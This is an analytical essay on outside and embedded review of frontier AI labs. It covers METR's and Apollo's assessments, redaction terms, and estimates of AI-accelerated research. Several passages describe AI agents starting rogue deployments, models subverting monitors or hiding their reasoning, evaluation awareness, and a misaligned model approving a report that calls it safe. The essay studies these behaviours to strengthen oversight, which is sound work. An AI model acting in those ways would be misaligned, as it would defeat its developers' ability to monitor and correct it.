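METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. One reason was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Research might still speed up enough to be dangerous if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while humans only chose the direction. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had had only the original report,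 it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR agreed with Anthropic's claim, but for reasons that Anthropic had not given, and someone who reads only that they agreed would miss this. Those reasons are also unavailable for a model that a company keeps to itself, because a reviewer cannot point to months of uneventful public use. By August, Anthropic had such a model, known as Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than its best released model.

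### Who decides whether a review happens

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes the four criteria for redactions. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and a reason to be candid. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic redacts only what the law or the protection of its legal rights requires. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

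These are good terms, but Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so significant that outsiders cannot meaningfully assess the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Its executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) decide whether the redactions are significant. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities could therefore conclude that it needs no outside review.

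The Trust can ask for a review in other cases. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" because it used only the internal version of the report. The reviewers had started under older terms that still let Anthropic veto or redact what they wrote, but Anthropic did neither.

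### Assessing four companies at once

A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may also adopt the developer's idea of what matters. METR instead made its own case about the risk when it worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March 2026. It also assessed each company as a whole rather than one model at the time of its release.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, explains the process. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and supplied confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that did not require their approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR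 made minor edits after they commented.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, and incidents that companies had privately reported to METR. It gave little weight to artificial tests of whether models would choose to misbehave. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments very hard to shut down. It expected that doing so would become considerably easier for agents in the following months.

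Companies could not edit these conclusions, but METR confirms that it offered participants the option to withdraw without the public finding out, at any point before they approved the release of confidential information. Because the private reports came before that approval, a company could have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn.

Suppose six companies join a similar exercise and three of them have serious safety problems. Two of these three dislike their private reports and leave, so the public report covers only four companies, one of which has serious problems. Readers see a rate of 25 percent when the rate among all six was 50 percent. They can't correct for this because they don't know that six companies started. This is worse than the veto in March, when METR could at least tell people that a review was under way.

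METR's report would look the same whether or not a company had withdrawn from the review. If one did withdraw, it probably had more to hide than those that stayed, so the true picture would be worse than the published one. That possibility does little to weaken the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible at the companies that took part. But it makes the reassuring finding, that such deployments would not have been very robust, harder to extend to the rest of the industry.

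The option of a silent exit also gives companies some bargaining power, even if none of them uses it. METR says it offered this option partly because it needed good working relationships, and that the same need made it slower to challenge redactions. Companies could remove or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Donations fund METR, but it also receives model access and computing credits from companies it assesses. METR deserves credit for disclosing these compromises, and it says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

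### When the reviewer is the company's own model

Anthropic also asked a copy of one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review a draft of the August 2026 risk report. The model had access to internal documents and the company's code and Slack channels, and was asked to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or excessively redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web.

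Claude first disclosed its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but wrote that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked into the training data. It objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail.

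A reviewer like this can search far more internal material in half an hour than a small outside team could read in a month, and the company does not have to share its secrets with anyone new. It can also compare a report with what employees were writing to each other at the time, whereas METR's reviewers in 2025 had one employee interview to rely on. Claude revealed, for instance, that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the official estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

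The main problem with using a company's own AI model as the reviewer is that the company trained it, chose what it could read and wrote its instructions. The company could also run the review ten times and publish the most favorable result, unless it had promised beforehand to publish the first. Readers are worried that the model might be misaligned, and its approval is least trustworthy if it is, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve a report that called it safe.

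If a company's own model is biased towards approving the company's reports, the model's objections are more informative than its approvals. Suppose it would approve 95 percent of sound reports but also 80 percent of flawed ones. A reader who starts out thinking a report is equally likely to be sound or flawed should be only 54 percent sure it is sound if the model approves it, but 80 percent sure it is flawed if the model objects. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds for any reviewer biased towards approval. The best use of a company's own model may therefore be to find leads for outside human reviewers, who can ask to see the redacted incident.

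### How outside review meets the five conditions

A reviewer normally knows which models a risk report covers, but the report can go out of date quickly. METR began its review of the research-automation section on 6 March 2026 and published it in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR had to state that neither the report nor the review applied to it. The review met the right-system condition for Opus 4.6, but many readers would have been more interested in the newer model.

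Reviewers can make the evidence more complete by asking for more, but they may not think to ask about something the developer has overlooked. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company disclosed the gap in August and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February. METR had not reviewed the sections on biological weapons, but a reviewer who had read them would have found no mention of the problem.

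Outside review is weak at checking whether evidence is authentic. A reviewer who read only the developer's report would have no reason to suspect the relabelled results in the invented milestone. To discover them, the reviewer would need to know which logs or staff to ask for, and the company would have to agree to the request.

Outside reviewers add most by checking whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence. Someone who knows the field would quickly ask who wrote the 500 sabotage attempts and how subtle they were. METR raised objections of this kind to the 16-person survey by thinking carefully about what the answers could show, without having to catch Anthropic in a lie.

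The reviewer's freedom to publish largely determines whether the public gets a faithful report. A developer cannot easily exaggerate a reviewer's support when the reviewer has published its own reasons. This protection is weaker when the developer can veto publication or when a reviewer withdraws without publicly explaining why. By November 2026, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted METR's work and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Anthropic still removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

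## On what terms do evaluators work inside AI companies?

METR found the missing answer in Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic agreed to share more about its follow-up conversations. An embedded evaluator, with a company laptop and login, might have found it by reading the raw responses. Embedded evaluators can look for evidence that nobody thought to give them. The terms they agree with the company determine how much they can examine and how much they can tell the public.

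### Why evaluators asked to move inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a perfect test of the final checkpoint would have come too late to catch the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development.

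Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. During that time, a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or poison its successor. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm. Testing Anthropic's public product, for instance, would not have revealed that the company had failed to run the filters on its contractor platforms for almost a year. Apollo's remaining argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. An evaluator inside the company may be able to avoid this problem by reading records of the model's real work.

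In the invented milestone, an embedded evaluator who could search the company's records might find the three test runs that the developer held back, or notice that a relabelled table did not match the original logs. Embedding could therefore help most with checking that evidence is complete and authentic, which is hard for an outside reviewer to do. But this works only if the evaluator is free to search, because one who sees only what the company has approved is in the same position as an outside reviewer.

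Inside access can also help an evaluator examine the right system. An AI agent combines a model with other software, known as a harness. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said at a conference in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore miss what the agent can do. Solaiman also said that evaluators need the right expertise and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Inside access solves neither problem, so drawing sound conclusions remains as difficult inside the company as outside it.

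### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down development, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

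Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In Anthropic's paraphrase, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This commitment is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could arguably satisfy it by hiring one independent firm to read a few documents.

"Employee-like" is more demanding but also vague, since an intern and the head of a safety team are both employees. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, offers a definition. It has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want evaluators to have access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk candidly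 and one-to-one with relevant staff. The signatories accept exceptions to protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

This is one of the letter's five demands. Another is independence, meaning that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, no payment should depend on the findings, and evaluators should have full editorial control. The signatories also want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

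The demand for transparency covers the evaluators' methods, findings and working terms. Companies could still redact material to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, but only through a time-limited process. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to take concerns directly to the company's board, to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and to keep their funding even if their findings are unflattering.

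### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of OpenAI's terms. Transluce describes its own terms in some detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

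| Agreement | Staff and duration | Systems open to them | Who sets the questions | Pay | Grounds for redaction | Right to say that something was redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Amodei pledged ongoing access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Broad remit covering risks, incidents and practices | None for the assessment of August to October; free tokens | Predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Yes, and METR may say whether it thinks the redaction justified |
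| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems; approved staff | Four agreed claims about subversion | — | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | — | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR, within that run and the agreed access | — | Confidential information | — |
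| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their written reasoning; selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Transluce, within a review of OpenAI's alignment tests | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Model internals | Focus on monitoring and debugging training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — | Confidential information | — |

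METR has the widest access at Anthropic. Its staff have company equipment and office space, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. But METR's team is small and could easily run out of time before reading all the documents available to it. Its first assessment at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people between 12 August and 29 October and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

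Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in categories that it describes as narrow. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the examples in the table. Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs to one of these categories, so it partly controls how narrow they are. METR may publicly describe and dispute the redactions, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee in December that the company would not let it see the unredacted version of METR's first report.

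OpenAI's grounds for redacting Transluce's report are broader. They include "other non-public information", which could cover nearly all of an embedded evaluator's evidence, since its job is to learn things that are not public. Readers therefore depend heavily on Transluce's right to tell them when a restriction has affected its conclusions. Such a disclosure helps them judge how far to trust the report, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

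More seriously, the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though OpenAI will let it study at least one. Internal use was one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's alignment tests work well on a released model but miss frequent deception in an internal one. It could publish only the reassuring finding. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them but has no evident duty to tell the public.

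These terms are still clearly better than those OpenAI offered a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers at the time. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. The contracts also defined the testers' own work, and even the terms of the agreement, as confidential, so a tester who found the terms too restrictive might have needed OpenAI's permission to explain why. In the new pilot, Transluce will report what extra access it requested, whether OpenAI agreed, and how OpenAI's answers affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency".

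OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to the principles for outside assessors that it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI broke a promise, since publishing that would not help anyone attack its systems. A delay can also leave readers with a report on an old model, or make them think a company had always been as careful as it became after the evaluator complained.

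### How Apollo tests safety claims

Apollo's work at OpenAI is about subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the developer's means of control. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert; that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion; that models have not attempted it during internal use; and that if a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

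This follows a design that Apollo Research proposed in September. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines the evaluator's job as verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. Many of the principles build on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Under this method, both sides must agree in advance on what a good result would be. A company that says its training process is safe can later argue about what "safe" meant, but it has much less room to argue if it said that training did not reward a particular kind of behaviour.

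To test the claim about training, Apollo will have access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions OpenAI made during training. It could look for cases where a model earned a high reward for getting around its overseers, then check whether later checkpoints did so more often. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project as building on earlier joint work, in which Apollo and OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what a user has asked for as reinforcement learning goes on.

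Three of the four claims are that something does not happen, which is much easier to disprove than to prove. One clear case of a model disabling a monitor during internal use would show that models have attempted subversion. A search that finds no cases shows only that attempts are rarer than some level, which depends on how much Apollo reads. If models attempted subversion in one out of every 10,000 internal sessions, Apollo could read 5,000 sessions chosen at random, recognise every attempt in them, and still have about a 61 percent chance of finding none. It would have to read about 30,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

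The number of sessions Apollo needs to read also depends on whether it can detect subversive reasoning. If it recognises only half of the attempts it reads, it needs about 60,000 sessions for the same confidence. If models have learned to hide their reasoning completely, reading more sessions may not help. If Apollo can't establish that it would notice subversive reasoning, it should be much less confident about what models have done internally. Readers should check its finding on detectability before being reassured by the others.

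Apollo's reports will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. Listing those questions matters because a claim can end up neither verified nor falsified. If Apollo does not get enough transcripts to judge internal use, for example, the claim remains open. A company might shorten this to "Apollo found no evidence of subversion", which would be true but misleading.

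Cotra's objection that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify applies to this design. Apollo's four claims partly answer it, because they are far more specific than most of what companies publish, but they leave a problem of measurement. For example, Apollo and OpenAI could agree on the claim that "strong evaluations" do not elicit subversion and still disagree about how strong an evaluation must be.

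An evaluator who tests a fixed set of claims may also miss a danger that none of them covers. For example, all four of Apollo's claims could be true even if OpenAI were very slow to respond when a monitor raised an alarm. METR's assessment at OpenAI is more open-ended. METR will look for misaligned behaviour within one very large training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will decide for itself which searches and experiments to try first. This approach is more likely to uncover unexpected problems, but its findings are harder to turn into a clear yes or no. It makes sense for OpenAI to try both approaches, especially since nobody yet knows which will work better.

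### When the evidence comes from an employee

Some of the best evidence in a company is what its staff know, such as that a test failed twice before it passed or that a manager overruled a warning. Apollo can learn such things from OpenAI employees, but it cannot publish information based on those discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

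Suppose the developer in the invented milestone applied the same rule, and an engineer told an embedded evaluator that the team had run the sabotage test four times. The evaluator could ask the company to attest that there were four runs, or search the test records for the other three and publish them without relying on the engineer. If the company refused and the evaluator couldn't find the records, the evaluator could report that the company had declined to confirm something relevant to whether the evidence was complete.

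This rule is sensible because employees can be wrong, evaluators can misunderstand them, and a remark over lunch may sound like an official finding once it appears in a report. Staff may also speak more freely if they know their words will not be published without further evidence. A formal attestation is more useful to readers than an anonymous remark because the company is accountable for it.

However, the rule can expose an evaluator's sources. To request an attestation, the evaluator has to tell the company what it wants confirmed. If only three people knew about the earlier runs, the company can probably guess who talked. Employees who realise this may keep quiet, particularly at a company that has just dismissed colleagues who worked closely with outsiders. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed all three, says that the way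 the company communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Limited access makes the rule stricter. An evaluator who can search all the test records rarely needs an attestation, because it can usually check a tip itself. An evaluator who sees only selected records may have to ask the company to confirm the tip or open the records that would prove it, and the company could refuse both requests.

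Readers learn more from a refusal to attest than from ordinary silence, because they know the evaluator had heard something it considered relevant. But they don't learn whether OpenAI refused because the employee was mistaken or because the fact was a trade secret or embarrassing. Apollo could make refusals more useful by reporting how many attestations it asked for and how many OpenAI declined. One refusal out of twenty would mean little, but fifteen would be a reason to distrust the whole assessment.

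### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's November programme fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

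Apollo has said that OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo's evaluators. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This makes it hard for an employee to raise a concern discreetly and makes evaluators less likely to learn about problems they did not know to ask about. Von Arx thinks employees are valuable because they "help you find your blind spots".

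Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak knew this kind of work well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident, but he also had a grievance against the company. Transluce, which had no such grievance, reached much the same view of its own terms, writing that its access was "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access.

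OpenAI argues that evaluators need access that suits their questions, so it gives each organisation some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance for frontier models, said these included some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

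Limited access does have advantages. Slack can contain personal information, legal advice and customers' secrets, and giving more people access increases the security risk. A team with six weeks may also accomplish more with a clear question and a well-chosen set of records. These are good reasons for a cautious pilot, but they don't justify calling it employee-like access, and OpenAI could have considered them before Altman made his promise. OpenAI's point about the lack of standards is even weaker, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published a usable definition two months earlier and Anthropic had already given METR broader access.

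OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz considers this plausible but says that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention. That seems right, since OpenAI partnered with capable independent evaluators but did not treat them like employees. Mowshowitz is still glad that the programme exists, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

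### Who can end the arrangement

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison fits METR's daily work but not its authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't remove an examiner for asking questions it dislikes. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and doubts that METR has enough staff or independence for the job.

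The evaluators at OpenAI are in a similar position. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, all of whom belong to OpenAI or the foundation that helps oversee it. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore have to negotiate the terms of the second assessment while deciding how bluntly to write about the first.

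By 15 December, Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Laws could guarantee access that a company cannot withdraw after a critical report, and public money could make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill. Without such laws, an evaluator's best protection is to publicly announce the dates, questions and terms of its assessment. The company can still end the assessment early, but doing so would be much more conspicuous than never having invited an evaluator.

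## What did METR find inside Anthropic, and how much of it can readers check?

METR's staff had been working inside Anthropic for two days when the company published its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) highlighted the report's claims that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

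The private version stated this with less confidence and gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, METR used numbers in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because 1.97 and 2 differ by only 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure the speed of research nearly that precisely.

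### Why a factor of two matters

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect that its models are improving as much in one year as they would in two years at a baseline rate. This second way also requires that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

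The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace of progress with both the pace the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before it had that help. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on some scale, gained 18 a year in their best sustained period, and now gain 32. The current pace is more than double the usual one but less than double the best one.

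Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

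Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason for more caution, but it does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. So METR could agree that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low and still think it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's main complaint was that Anthropic's public version understated the acceleration.

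Anthropic had also updated its policy's threshold for automated research since its February report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In May, METR had found the February report's case on automated research inadequate. The two reports' conclusions therefore come from different tests.

### What METR saw

In its 5 November report on eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR describes its access as unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also interviewed staff and saw data on headcount and employees' use of AI.

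METR's evidence included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With these dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline, whereas outsiders see only release dates.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa says the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed and on what staff said about them.

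### How fast were the models improving?

A benchmark that separated strong models from weak ones in 2024 may be too easy for every new model in 2026, so nobody can measure two years of progress with a single benchmark. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR used scores from Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, including scores for unreleased models.

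In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives a recent trend of 29 points a year, taken from METR's graph. That would make the earlier trend about 15 points a year.

METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out other sources, such as the choice of models. If it captured all the uncertainty, there would be roughly a 40 percent chance that the true figure was above two.

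METR also had to assume a distribution of task difficulty. Suppose three successive models solve 60, 80 and 90 percent of the tasks in a benchmark. The second improvement looks smaller than the first, but it may be larger if the remaining tasks were much harder. When METR varied its assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

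When METR included models from all developers, it got a figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR based its headline estimate on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the team said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. The estimate is limited to well-specified tasks, such as fixing a known bug, which are much easier to grade than tasks like choosing a promising research question. Progress on the first kind of task may not carry over to the second.

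Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is mildly reassuring, since researchers who expected little acceleration were less likely to read a doubling into ambiguous data.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

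If these estimates are right, Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so it is now about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's public claim in August was about this comparison with its present speed without AI. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed, even if its speed had doubled mostly because of AI.

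Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much credit AI deserved. One researcher told METR that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Employees who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

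Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) helps reconcile a twelvefold gain for researchers with a doubling of progress by explaining why the first number should be much larger. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If each contributes half of the usual progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

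Finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power is fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times as much work. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten, surprisingly close to the twelve in the polls.

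The agreement does not show that the polls were accurate. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and an emoji poll does little to correct for that. In the half-and-half version of this model, ignoring the problem of harder ideas, a twelvefold gain in labour would make total progress about 2.2 times as fast. If staff overestimated their gain by a factor of three, the true gain would be fourfold and total progress would be only 1.5 times as fast.

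### Which findings can readers check?

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Readers can therefore check some of the main findings much more fully than others.

| Finding | What supports it | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores have risen faster since October 2025 | METR's published graph, using scores from Anthropic | Refit the trend and compare the public models with Epoch AI's index |
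| The change was more than a single jump | Partly the scores of unreleased models | See the scores but not test the models |
| Overall progress is about twice as fast | The index, redacted evidence and the majority view of METR's team | Examine only the evidence from the index |
| AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration | Redacted reasons and METR's subjective estimate | Consider whether other causes would fit the public data |
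| No bottleneck clearly prevents further acceleration | An analysis that Anthropic redacted | Rely on METR |
| One of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97 | Figures in the private risk report | Rely on METR |

Readers began testing the first two findings within days. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways, for example without trend lines and with only the public models. dprkay accepted that METR's analysis ruled out the possibility that Anthropic had made a single large jump with Mythos, its largest family of models, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. But a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fit the data quite well.

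This difference matters for the threshold because a single jump gives a company an extra year's progress once, while a steeper slope gives it that much every year. Scores from the unreleased models helped METR distinguish between the two by adding recent points to the graph. Anthropic supplied those scores, and nobody outside the company can run the models to confirm them.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes a stronger challenge to the finding about AI's role. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that Epoch AI's public index also shows Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast from late 2025, which independently supports METR's finding that something changed. But the index shows a similar acceleration in OpenAI's models in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's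 acceleration may therefore have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, a year later.

METR's account is partly compatible with this, since METR also thinks that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress was still so fast in October 2026. By nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's progress stayed on its new, steeper line after 2024 without much help from agents, so Anthropic's continued fast progress does not by itself show that AI was responsible. METR may have good evidence that it was, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

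Public data may eventually help to settle this. Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating as its models become better researchers if AI assistance is the main cause, but should stay close to the new trend line if the cause was a late change in training methods. Checking an early warning this way is slow, so it hardly helps someone who has to decide now.

### Anthropic changes its answer

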